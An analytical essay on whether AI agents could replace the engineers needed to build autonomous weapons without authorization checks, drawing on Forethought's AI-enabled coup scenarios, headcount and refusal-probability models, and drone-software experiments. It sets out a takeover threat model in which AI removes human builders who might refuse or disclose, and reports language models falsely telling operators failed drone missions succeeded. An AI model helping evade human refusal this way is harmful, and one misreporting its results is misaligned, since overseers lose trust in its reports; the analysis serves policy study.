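# Could AI systems replace the engineers needed to build an autonomous weapon?

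## The argument and its premises

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The definition concerns what the weapon does, so a device without artificial intelligence (AI) can meet it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a subset of lethal autonomous weapons.

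Any state that fields autonomous weapons has to decide whose approval is enough to make them fire. Armies of human soldiers never needed a complete answer, because orders passed through many people, any of whom could refuse. The research organisation Forethought, in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. A machine that simply obeys removes this safeguard. One way to restore some of it is an authorization check, a requirement built into a weapon's software or hardware that certain people approve before it can use force. Forethought wants more people to work out such "multi-party authorization schemes", along with other rules that would make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents.

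An authorization check restrains only the weapon that contains it. Even if a state fits one to every drone in its arsenal, someone could still build a replacement weapon, meaning a new autonomous weapon without the check. The law offers limited protection, at least in the United States. According to Forethought, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons there, and the government could rescind it at any time.

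So far the builders have been the larger obstacle. Designing a weapon, testing it and getting it into production has taken a lot of skilled people a long time, and skilled people can refuse, talk to a journalist or a legislator, or work slowly until somebody intervenes. The South Korean episode is only indirect evidence for this, since it concerned officers who command force, not the people who build weapons. An engineer who hears that the approval module is no longer in the specification is further from the harm than the officers were, and less sure that there will be any. But like the officers, the engineer has a part in work that the person giving the order cannot do alone.

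The question is whether AI agents could take over the engineers' work. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a many-step task with tools such as a code editor, a simulator or a design program. The argument is about using AI to build the weapon, which is separate from how much AI the weapon itself contains, since agents might build a weapon with hardly any AI in it.

### The published case

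The fullest published statement of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, about the danger that one person or a very small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It describes four ways to do this with military AI. In three, the plotters take control of the state's own machines, either because the command structure gives one person's orders too much weight, because a developer has hidden a loyalty in the software, or because somebody hacks it. The fourth, a "rapid, secret build-out of military force", is the only one that works even if the army has never deployed an autonomous system. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, calls this "self-built hard power".

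Forethought argues that building significant military force is currently slow and visible. It takes many people a long time, and a government would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. Two changes would remove this protection. AI from a single project could contribute more thought to military research in months than the rest of the world contributes in a decade, which would make development much faster. And once AI can do physical as well as mental work, plotters could design and manufacture weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", which would make the effort much harder to notice.

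In a scenario that illustrates this, a company automates its own AI research, then other mental work, then manual work, and replaces all its employees. It invents years' worth of technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones to neutralise key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. The company already owns an automated industrial economy by the time anyone orders a drone, so designing the drone is presumably the easy part.

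The scenario relies on a calculation of how much labour AI could supply. Forethought estimates that if, by 2030, an AI system needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same thinking, an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Its worked example uses one to ten billion. Running nonstop, each copy would work about five times as many hours as a human employee, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion people. Each copy would also do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day.

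All of that is thinking, but building a weapon also takes physical work. Adding designers shortens a project to the extent that a shortage of designers was delaying it. It does much less to reduce delays caused by late parts or by prototypes that have to be destroyed in tests at a range. Forethought addresses this limit by assuming that AI will do the physical work too, through robots.

Forethought's report, published in April 2025, assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development and several other fields, with capabilities "much more advanced than they are today". Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, and adds that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If AI beats every expert at every job a weapon requires, and robots are equally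 capable, the conclusion follows almost by definition. What follows is much less clear if AI is excellent at some of those jobs and poor at others, which would happen first.

Davidson has been cautious about the build-out. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked him whether a head of state with exclusive access to the best AI could take power without first getting loyal AI systems into the armed forces. Davidson called it "basically unclear". He said the answer is yes for someone who accepts "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. On that view, the head of state could set up automated factories, perhaps under a military research project, and quickly make fully automated weapons there without ever connecting them with the official military. Davidson thought it more obvious that the head of state would use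 the AI to work out how to get obedient systems into the existing forces.

That ranking makes sense for a state without authorization checks. If using the army's own weapons requires approval from several people, the easier route is blocked or at least harder, and the secret build-out becomes more appealing. Forethought seems to have recognized this, since its table of proposed rules pairs shared approval with a flawed command structure, and government oversight of weapons development with the secret build-out.

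Estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled coup do not give a separate figure for coups in which AI systems replace the engineers needed to build autonomous weapons. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate as 10% over the next 30 years, but that covers several methods, and this one could account for only a small share of the risk.

Others expect the necessary AI sooner than Forethought assumed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a year or two away and will be able to build things autonomously, including weapons systems. His best-known military worry, however, is about who operates a force. The Decoder describes it as a fear of too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people running a drone army, and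 Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) puts the number at one. A drone army with a single operator may still have taken thousands of people to build, and any of them might have asked why the approval step was missing.

### Six premises

The argument about builders, without the scenery of the coup scenario, comes to this:

1. Building an autonomous weapon now needs many knowing participants and much time.
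2. AI agents can write the software.
3. AI agents can do the hardware engineering, from the vehicle to the electronics.
4. AI agents can carry the testing and the integration, which means making separately built parts work together as one system.
5. Production needs few knowing participants.
6. The AI, and the company that provides it, will comply.

Therefore a small group can build a replacement weapon quickly.

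A knowing participant is someone who works on the project and understands what it is for. The distinction matters because only people who understand a project can object to its purpose. A firm that sells motors to a thousand customers is no obstacle to one of them if it doesn't know what that customer is building. Everyone on the floor of a government arms plant knows that the product is a weapon, but they may not know that a particular model will fire on one person's order. Workers who don't know this are not knowing participants in the relevant sense, and the part of the software that allows it may be one that very few people ever read.

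The first premise is about the present and doesn't mention AI, but the argument depends on it. If five people could already build such a weapon in a month, authorization checks would be insecure regardless of progress in AI. Evidence that small teams had built autonomous weapons without AI assistance would therefore weaken the case that AI makes the difference, but it would also make the underlying worry more serious.

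Software comes ahead of hardware and testing because its results are easier to check. Davidson told AXRP that he expects AI to master coding and mathematics early because a computer can check the results automatically, and that skill at political strategy will probably lag because it lacks such checks. The same reasoning should apply to hardware. Engineers can test a program in seconds at almost no cost, but they have to build a vehicle before they can test it. Simulation narrows this gap, though how much is disputed.

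Davidson has his own doubts about integration. He expects a future military to use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general AI model to run all its robots and drones. He told AXRP that designing all this so that a small group secretly keeps control of the whole "might just turn out not to be doable". His doubts apply only partly to a replacement weapon, because he was thinking of a company that hides its control inside forces that military contractors inspect, with human reviewers or other AIs looking for flaws. Someone building a separate weapon has no such inspectors to fool and can settle for something far simpler than an army. They would still have to get many parts to work together, which is difficult and could go wrong in ways nobody predicted.

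The production premise assumes less than Forethought's version, in which robots replace the workers to keep the project secret. It requires only that the workers not understand what they are building, so it does not depend on robots. Forethought's version could fail because the robots are not good enough, whereas this one could fail because the workers work out what they are building.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion's last word, "quickly", because most of them concern people rather than time. Replacing an engineer with an agent usually does save time, because the agent works faster and can work around the clock. But production can still be slow when few of the participants know what they are making, and so can a test programme that no human attends. To support "quickly", the argument also needs the assumption that the remaining steps are short.

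The premises are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a middling probability, multiply, and conclude that the result is negligible. An AI agent that can design a sound airframe and get its electronics working can almost certainly write the software as well, and whatever makes agents better engineers will probably make several premises more likely to be true. Compliance may become less likely as agents improve. Forethought expects that developers will probably not release the most powerful capabilities, including military research, to the public for safety reasons, so fewer people may be able to use the agents that are best at weapons work.

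### No builders, or fewer

"A small group" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no humans build the replacement weapon. Someone gives the order, and AI agents and machines do the rest. This is the reading in Forethought's scenario, where the company has already replaced every employee. On the weak reading, a few dozen people do work that used to take hundreds.

The strong reading requires nearly every premise on the list to hold fully. A single integration fault that the agents cannot fix stops the project, however good the code is, because nobody else is there to fix it. Production has to run with no knowing participants, so either robots do it or every worker and supplier remains unaware of its purpose until the end. The AI also has to comply at every step, because nobody is there to do a step it refuses. Only the premise about how many people the work takes today can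 be somewhat inaccurate, because needing no people would be a change whether the current number is forty or four hundred.

The weak reading requires much less of the agents, because people can do the work the agents do worst. If the agents can write nearly all the software but are hopeless on a test range, the few dozen people can be test engineers. If a model declines to work on one component, a human can do that work. The weak reading still needs the opening premise and a large saving in labor somewhere. Whether agents can provide that saving depends heavily on what the hundreds of engineers do. A good coding agent may be enough by itself if most of them write code, but it changes little if most of them build prototypes and trace wiring faults.

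The weak conclusion is still worrying, even though a project with a few dozen engineers keeps some of the old protection because any of them could reveal it. A leader who needs thirty engineers rather than hundreds can more easily choose them for loyalty or for what they stand to gain. The weak conclusion could also come true before AI surpasses every expert, since it requires only agents that are good at most of the work. That might happen before governments have adopted any of the protections that Forethought recommends.

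### Three possible builders

How hard each premise is to satisfy depends on who is building the weapon. Three cases cover most of the range: a head of state with a defence budget, an executive of an AI company, and a small cell without a state's resources.

The head of state starts with the most resources, including factories, test ranges, secrecy rules and suppliers who are used to not asking questions. Forethought imagines a head of state or senior military official who abuses procurement procedures to build a personal guard. This could succeed with most of the workforce still in place, because they can keep building weapons as usual, believing that the usual checks apply. The ruler needs to replace only the people who would notice that the checks are missing. If these are mainly programmers and testers, the argument depends mostly on the premises about software and testing. But a government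 project also leaves a record of budgets and contracts, which legislators in a democracy are responsible for reviewing.

The ruler also does not need to match the regular army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explained on AXRP that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone believe that the outcome is already decided. A tenth of the military can be enough if the rest stay where they are because they are unsure what their colleagues think. A modest number of replacement weapons might serve the same purpose, although it is unclear whether soldiers would see a swarm of unfamiliar drones as a sign that resistance is useless or as an attack they should resist.

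The AI company executive is in nearly the opposite position. The company runs the agents and employs the people who decide what they will refuse, so the executive can arrange compliance more easily than anyone else could, if the staff go along with it. But the executive has no arms industry. Filan asked on AXRP why arms manufacturers have never used their industry to seize power, and Davidson gave two reasons. Their weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and there are several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one, two or three companies might come to hold all the most powerful AI. A company would then be making every part of a military force. Davidson's reply covers the use of the weapons better than their manufacture. An AI company today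 would have to buy, hire or build nearly everything needed for production, and a government with its own reasons to monitor the company would be watching.

Forethought sees the biggest risks in leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and its analysis does not include the small cell. The cell belongs in the range because the argument, if it holds, does not obviously apply only to people who already have power. A cell has few members by definition, so the argument applies to it only if something close to the strong reading is true. It either rents its agents from a provider that may refuse or runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. It buys its parts on the open market and tests wherever nobody is looking. Its one advantage is that it can settle for less. A cell planning a single attack might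 need only one weapon that works once, while a head of state who wants to hold a capital needs a number of weapons that work when ordered.

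## How many people and how much time: the two barriers

The first premise is that building an autonomous weapon takes many knowing participants and a long time. The staffing barrier is the number of people whose knowing cooperation a project needs, and the delay barrier is the time from the decision to build to a usable weapon. A long schedule adds to the protection that a large staff gives, because a legislature, a court or a rival in government has time to act on what an objector reveals. AI could greatly lower one barrier and leave the other roughly unchanged.

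### Who does the work

A weapons programme begins when a few officers and systems engineers decide what the weapon has to do and whose approval it needs before it fires, so they always know whether it will have an authorization check. Aeronautical, structural and propulsion engineers then design the vehicle, and technicians make the prototype parts. Electrical engineers design the electronics. Programmers write the control software, and machine-learning engineers train the target recognition on data that others have collected and labelled.

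Integration needs engineers who understand several of these fields at once. Blue Force Technologies, a small aerospace firm in North Carolina, did some of this work on its uncrewed jet, Fury, before it had an aircraft to test. The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury* describes a welded steel frame holding real actuators and other systems, which engineers linked to computers to see how the hardware and software worked together. Trials need test engineers, range crews and safety staff, and production needs process engineers, buyers, machinists, assemblers and inspectors.

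In practice the stages overlap, and a failed trial can send work back to the programmers or the wing designers. Experience from earlier programmes also helps. The defence company Anduril bought Fury from Blue Force. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* reports that a Lockheed Martin vice-president who heard Anduril describe its work on the aircraft liked the team's mix of engineers who had developed fighters before and newcomers from companies such as Google.

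These workers do not all learn the same things about the weapon. An engineer can design its power supply without knowing whose approval it needs to fire, but the programmer who writes the approval software has to know. A test engineer who runs the finished weapon through a whole mission would probably notice that nobody had to approve the shot.

### What recent programmes took

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2026 that the Pentagon's largest programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports the figure correctly in the text, but its headline wrongly gives it as the length of the delay. The programmes include destroyers and bomber radars, so the average is a poor guide to how long a drone takes. The Pentagon's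 fast track, meant to deliver within two to five years, has not helped much, because programmes enter it with technology that isn't ready. GAO judged the technology immature in seven of eight current projects. A builder who uses mature parts avoids that source of delay.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, has moved much faster. Anduril's aircraft for the programme, the YFQ-44A, is a version of Fury. Anduril's own figure for the time from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up" is 556 days, given by Jason Levin, a senior vice-president, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. In *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025), a company spokesperson attributed the speed to an intense focus on schedule, close work with the customer and a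 simple vehicle design. Anduril announced the flight on 31 October 2025. Counting back 556 days gives 23 April 2024, and the Air Force chose Anduril to build the aircraft that month.

Calling Fury "clean-sheet" is generous, because Anduril's engineers did not start from nothing, though they may well have redrawn much of the aircraft after April 2024. Aerospace America quotes Levin as saying that before Anduril met Blue Force, "we just had the idea of an airplane". When Anduril (2023) announced the purchase, it said Blue Force had been developing Fury since 2019. By then Fury had also passed a critical design review, a formal check that a design is complete enough to build, and wind-tunnel tests of its propulsion, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies*. The first flight came about six years after development began in 2019.

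The programme's other prototype, the YFQ-42A, has a similar history. Its maker, General Atomics, claims in *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing* (2025) that it built and flew the aircraft in "just over a year". The Air Force counted 16 months from the contract award, in a post included in The War Zone's *YFQ-42 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown For The First Time* (2025). The YFQ-42A also drew on earlier work. Its airframe follows a design approach from the XQ-67A drone, and its flight software reflects five years of development on another drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, according to Air Data News' *USAF and General Atomics fly first YFQ-42A CCA prototype*.

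An aircraft also needs more work after its first flight before it is a usable weapon. Anduril's aircraft first fired a missile in July 2026, using an inert missile and a simulated target. The company's new Ohio factory completed its first aircraft on 27 July, 27 months after the Air Force's selection, and the type was still not in service. AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* cites the development agency JobsOhio's figure of 126 days of work to build that aircraft. The type may never count as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, since officials insist that a human operator makes any decision to release munitions. Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) gives 4,000 planned jobs for the whole factory, where the jet is only the first product. One line there can build 150 of the jets a year.

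Blue Force gives a better idea of what a small team can do. The War Zone reported that the whole firm had about 90 people in 2023, and it also did design work and made carbon-fibre structures for other customers. If all 90 had worked only on Fury for four years, they would have put in 360 person-years, so the true figure must be well below that. With that work, the firm produced a reviewed design and did a good deal of ground testing, but it did not get an aircraft flying.

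The Pentagon's Replicator initiative is a useful case because much of the design work was already done. Some of the drones the Pentagon chose, such as the Switchblade 600, were existing products. It announced the initiative in August 2023, promised thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, and spent roughly half a billion dollars a year. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone effort until that summer, gave a similar account at an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), and added that thousands more were on contract.

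Aditi Kumar, another former official on the Brookings panel, recalled that everyone had first thought about hardware, when "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Allen said that his team spent about six months collecting data from different parts of the department before anyone could use it to develop autonomy. The staffing barrier didn't fall much either. The armed services handled purchasing, the regional commands worked out how to use the drones, and another office planned the testing, all doing their usual jobs faster. Senior officials told Robertson that the initiative had stayed on schedule largely because of one person's effort, that of the deputy secretary of defence (*The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, 2025). Deliveries have since increased. A newer Pentagon office sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to US Central Command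 in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

The premise therefore looks right for a jet, and for anyone who wants many dependable weapons, but weaker for a single small drone. Allen put the price of the small piloted drones common in Ukraine at about $1,000, and a team that buys its vehicle doesn't need anyone to design it. But Kumar thought that autonomy becomes markedly more complex once more than about 30 systems have to operate together.

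### The chance that nobody refuses

A simple model shows how much protection a large staff might give. Suppose that each of N knowing participants refuses or discloses with probability p, independently of the others. Each one goes along with the project with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − p)^N

If p is 2%, the chance that nobody refuses or leaks is about 7% for a team of 133, 38% for 48 and 90% for 5. It is 50% for a team of about 34. The two larger teams come from the worked example below. The 2% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often weapons engineers refuse or leak in such a case, and the true rate surely depends on what they think the weapon is for.

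The assumption most likely to fail is that each person decides independently whether to cooperate. A leader who hand-picks the staff is also trying to lower p, the chance that any one person refuses, and this can matter more than cutting the headcount. If selection lowers p from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that all 133 people cooperate rises to 51%, which is higher than the chance for a team of 48 with p at 2%. Automation would make selection easier, because 48 loyal engineers are easier to find than 133. With a team of 48 and p at 0.5%, the chance that everyone cooperates is 79%.

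Compartmentalizing the work lowers N instead. If managers divide the project so that only 20 of the 133 people know that the authorization check is missing, the probability that nobody objects is already 67%. Replacing the other 113 with AI agents would save a great deal of money but would not change that probability.

Colleagues who act together are harder to model. If p stays fixed, acting together favours the builder. In the extreme case, where all 133 people always make the same decision, there is a 2% chance that everyone refuses and a 98% chance that nobody does. But p will probably change once people start talking. An engineer with private doubts may speak up after learning that three others share them, or may keep quiet because everyone else in the room seems content.

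The model also counts refusal and disclosure as the same thing, although they work differently. One person can disclose, provided that somebody outside believes it and can act. One person who only refuses can usually be removed the same day and replaced the next week, so refusal tends to require several people. By shrinking the team, AI leaves fewer people who could refuse, but it also makes each refusal more damaging. In a team of five, where each member handles a whole stage, a single resignation might stop the project.

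### How much work is left

How far the headcount falls depends on which work the agents take over. If stage i needs hᵢ person-years of labour and AI automates a share aᵢ of it, the human work remaining is

H′ = Σ hᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the stages. The automated share has to be a net figure. If people spend a fifth of the old effort checking the agents' output, the share cannot be more than 80%.

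The following example is invented, and its percentages are not estimates of what AI can do today. It groups the stages into four, counting target recognition as part of software, and leaves out the requirements stage, which takes little labour.

| Stage | Person-years before | Share automated | Person-years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Hardware design | 40 | 60% | 16 |
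| Testing and integration | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Production | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Total | 200 | | 72 |

Completing 200 person-years of work in 18 months takes about 133 people, while completing 72 takes 48. If everyone involved knows what they are building, the smaller team raises the chance that nobody refuses or discloses the project from 7% to 38%, which still leaves the builder more likely than not to fail.

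Software was half of the original work but is only about a seventh of what remains, so even perfect coding agents would only cut the total to 62 person-years. Raising the automated share of testing and integration from 30% to 60% would cut it to 60. Even if agents did all the software work and all the hardware design, 46 person-years of testing and production would remain, or about 31 people working for 18 months. Production has the lowest automated share in the table, but more testing work remains because there was twice as much of it to begin with.

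Which people are left also matters. Suppose the work is compartmented, and only the testers and integrators see enough of the weapon to know that the check is missing. There are about 27 of them before automation and 19 after. The chance that none of them objects rises from 58% to 68%, a far smaller change than the rise from 7% to 38%, although the agents do the same amount of work in both cases.

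### How much time is left

Time follows a different formula, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the schedule runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI agents made 60% of an 18-month project, close to Anduril's 556 days, run ten times faster, that part would shrink from 10.8 months to about 1.1. The other 7.2 months would stay the same, so the project would take about 8.3 months. Infinitely fast agents would save only about one more month. Using agents for another fifth of the original schedule, at the same tenfold speed, would save more than three.

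The fraction f is a share of calendar time, which can be very different from a share of labour. In the invented example, software takes half of the person-years, but very little of the 18 months may depend on software if everyone is waiting for an engine.

The dates for Anduril's aircraft give a rough sense of the limit. Ground tests began in April 2025, a year after the selection, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The first missile shot came about 15 months later. If AI had eliminated the first year and changed nothing else, the aircraft would have reached the missile shot in 15 months instead of 27, or 1.8 times as fast. This calculation is crude because engineers keep correcting software and hardware throughout a test programme, and agents could make those corrections faster. A secret project might also run fewer trials than the Air Force does. Still,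 most of the 27 months came after the aircraft was ready to test.

The work that AI does worst sets a minimum for both formulas. If one stage can't be automated at all, all its labour remains in H′ and all the time the project spends waiting for it remains in the schedule, however good the agents are at everything else.

### Fewer people or less time

A builder cannot simply claim both savings at once. The 72 person-years left in the example would take 48 people 18 months. To finish in 8.3 months, the builder would need about 104 people, assuming that many could work at once without getting in each other's way. A team of five would need more than 14 years.

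Whether the slower, smaller team is safer from exposure depends on when people decide to speak. If each person decides once, on learning what the project is for, only the headcount matters. With a 2% chance that any one person speaks, the chance that everyone stays silent is 12% for 104 people and 90% for 5. But each further month on the project may bring a new chance that someone will decide to speak. If the risk is 2% for every 18 months that a person works there, total person-years matter instead, and the chance of silence is 38% for all three teams. Five people over 14 years would then be no safer than 48 people over 18 months, and only reducing the total human work would help.

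Some uses of AI affect only one of the barriers. If an agent takes over paperwork that wasn't delaying the project, the project needs fewer people but finishes no sooner. An agent that runs simulations overnight, which no employee had been doing, may save weeks without replacing anyone.

The Pentagon has recently lost staff without anything taking over their work. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that 40 of the 48 programmes GAO assessed had workforce problems, including heavier workloads and lost institutional knowledge at some. This is weak evidence about AI, since no capable agents replaced the people who left, but it does show that cutting staff doesn't by itself speed up the work. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, describes a GAO finding that workforce reductions had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how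 well they worked and how likely they were to survive. Anyone building a replacement weapon could likewise save people and months by skipping trials. A small cell might accept that risk, but a ruler would be relying on hundreds of weapons that nobody had checked for faults.

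## Software: how much of the code AI agents can write

Programming is probably the part of a weapons project that AI agents do best, largely because they can test and correct their own code without supervision. A coding agent plans a change, edits the files, runs the program or a set of tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

Retrying only helps if something can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, measured how much retries helped in a system that looks for faults in drone autopilots. One of its agents wrote a simulator test for each suspected fault, and the system rejected tests that didn't run or didn't match the fault. In a sample of 50 suspected faults, the agent produced a valid test for 36 on the first attempt, 43 by the second and 46 by the third. Retries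 helped a good deal, but a few tasks stayed hard. If every attempt had had the same independent 72% chance of success, the agent would have reached about 49 by the third.

The same loop is much less useful when the checks are poor. An agent that has to make a simulated drone hold its altitude gets a numerical result within seconds. But an agent's program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test, and someone has to decide what the tests should cover.

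### What agents could do by mid-2026

AI agents' ability to write software is usually measured by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The model's 80% time horizon is far shorter.

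Sixteen hours is two working days, and a 50% success rate is low for a project made up of many such tasks. If nobody corrected the failures, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand. Agents do better than that in practice because tests catch many failures and trying again takes little effort. The horizon therefore probably understates what an agent can do with good tests and a supervisor, and it may overstate what it can do without them.

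AI companies also report how much of their own code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the share at over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked this figure, and the company sells the model that wrote the code. Even if the figure is right, AI's share of the code can be very different from its share of programmers' work.

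The most impressive single project is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting means rewriting a program in another form without changing what it does. Sumner reported in July 2026 that agents supervised by one engineer ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Few large projects suit agents so well, because the old program shows what the new one should do in almost any situation. Someone building a new weapon has no such original to compare against, although they could reuse a lot of existing code.

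### A drone control station written by AI

The closest experiment to this scenario is a civilian one from August 2025. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had AI models write a control station for a small drone and wrote none of the code himself. A control station shows a pilot where the aircraft is and relays commands to take off, fly to a point on the map or return. Burke's could run on a small computer aboard the drone, and the pilot used it through a web browser.

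Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, described what he wanted to AI models in plain English and tested the results, first on the bench and then in the air. When something failed, he pasted the error message into the conversation and asked the model to fix it. In one stage he used five conversations of about 25 prompts each, mostly to report bugs. He did not check the code for mistakes himself. The models chose the software's structure, which Burke thought his own team would also have chosen, and added features he had not requested, such as a heads-up display.

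Burke used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 4.0, all of them old by late 2026. Most of his trouble came from the limits on how much text the models could keep track of. His first attempt stopped when the conversation reached its maximum length, and he set the project aside. With Gemini 2.5, which could take in five times as much text, he got the system into the air, but the model lost track of the early part of a conversation about halfway to its stated limit. He then moved to coding tools that handle many files at once, and switched models when one kept failing at the same task. When he asked for the code to be split into smaller files, the change introduced many new bugs.

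The finished program had about 10,000 lines and took roughly 100 hours of Burke's time, much of it spent waiting for the models to respond. He compares this with about 2,000 hours for a very similar control station that successive groups of students, and then Burke himself, wrote over four years. That would make the AI version 20 times quicker to write.

Both totals are rough. The hours Burke gives for the separate stages add up to 114. His student total is based on course credit, at nine hours a week, and comes to a little under 1,900 hours, so the ratio between them might be nearer 16. The students were also learning as they went, while Burke already knew what such a system should do when he began the AI version. The students' version had a login system and a database meant for fleets of drones, both missing from the AI version. A professional team would presumably have needed fewer hours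 than the students, but even a fivefold saving would be large.

In the final flights, the drone took off, flew to a chosen point and returned on commands from the web page. Earlier, the map had once failed to update and the drone had once failed to take off on command. Burke reports no known bugs in the final version, but the missions were short and simple, and he tested the connection only up to 100 metres. Because no human had audited the code, he flew over an empty field and kept a manual remote control in reserve.

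The models wrote only the middle layer of the drone's software. Below it, an existing open-source autopilot of about a million lines kept the drone level. Burke thought AI could not yet write such a program from scratch, but this matters less because open-source autopilots are already available. He also left out the layer above, in which a computer decides where to go, and which would make a weapon autonomous. Instead, the drone went where a person clicked.

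Burke believed that 10,000 lines was about as much as the models of the time could handle. The Bun port, eleven months later, was more than fifty times as large. Porting software is easier than writing new software, but not fifty times easier, so the limit he ran into has clearly risen.

### A larger system, with tests

Burke's next project, which first appeared in January 2026, needed more dependable software. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that lets a language model fly a drone by calling ready-made functions, such as taking off or going to a location. AI agents again did most of the programming. They also set up the simulations, ran the trials and drafted parts of the paper, while Ramos Silva and Burke supervised.

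This time the two authors reviewed all the code, and one of them reviewed the safety-critical parts again before any flight with a real aircraft. They also ran 937 unit tests, which check small pieces of the program separately, and 116 tests against a simulated autopilot. The released version passes all of them, but the paper lists several remaining defects, including a command that can report success when it has failed. The simulator tests covered only 61 of the server's 98 functions, and no one besides the two authors reviewed the work.

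The authors then had a range of language models fly missions through the server, nearly all in simulation. Of 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed. In 62 of the failures, the model told its operator that the mission had succeeded, though in 30 of those cases it was repeating a false success message from the server. One defect in the part of the server that runs missions caused 16 failures by leaving some of the route unflown. The authors describe the defects in this part as ordinary software bugs that unit tests can pin down.

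The researchers caught the false reports by scoring each flight from instrument records that the model could neither read nor write. A builder with no human engineers could also automate the comparison between reports and records. But the recording software itself had faults in at least 44% of the trials. The researchers discovered those faults by going back to the raw data, though they found that the records used for scoring were complete.

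The size of the team matters to the staffing barrier because two people supervised a project that would once have kept a group of programmers busy, though they started from an existing open-source server with 10 functions and relied on existing autopilots. They flew real drones in 27 of the scored trials, inside a cage and with a human pilot ready to take over, and 25 of those trials succeeded. Finding out how well simulator results carry over to real flight is more a testing problem than a programming one.

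### Agents that look for faults

If agents could also check code, a builder would need fewer reviewers. Liang and colleagues offer the best evidence for drones. In October 2026 they published a system in which agents read the code of two widely used open-source autopilots, suggest possible logic faults, write tests for them and study the simulated flights. Logic faults are hard to find because they often don't crash the program. In one case, a drone acknowledged an order to pause but kept flying.

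The agents suggested 428 faults. The system set aside 235 because confirming them would have required hardware that the simulator could not reproduce, such as a camera mount or a gripper. Of the other 193, it rejected 46 as false alarms and reported 147. Two human experts checked these, rejected 40 and merged some duplicates, which left 105 genuine faults that nobody had known about.

More than half of the 105 faults involved mishandled inputs, such as accepting an impossible value. Another 29 arose when different parts of the autopilot worked from inconsistent information. In 11 cases the autopilot broke the standard that drones use to communicate, and in 8 it failed to apply a safeguard. Human programmers maintain these autopilots and many people fly them, so the faults partly reflect the quality of human code. Anyone who builds on this software also inherits the faults that haven't been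 found.

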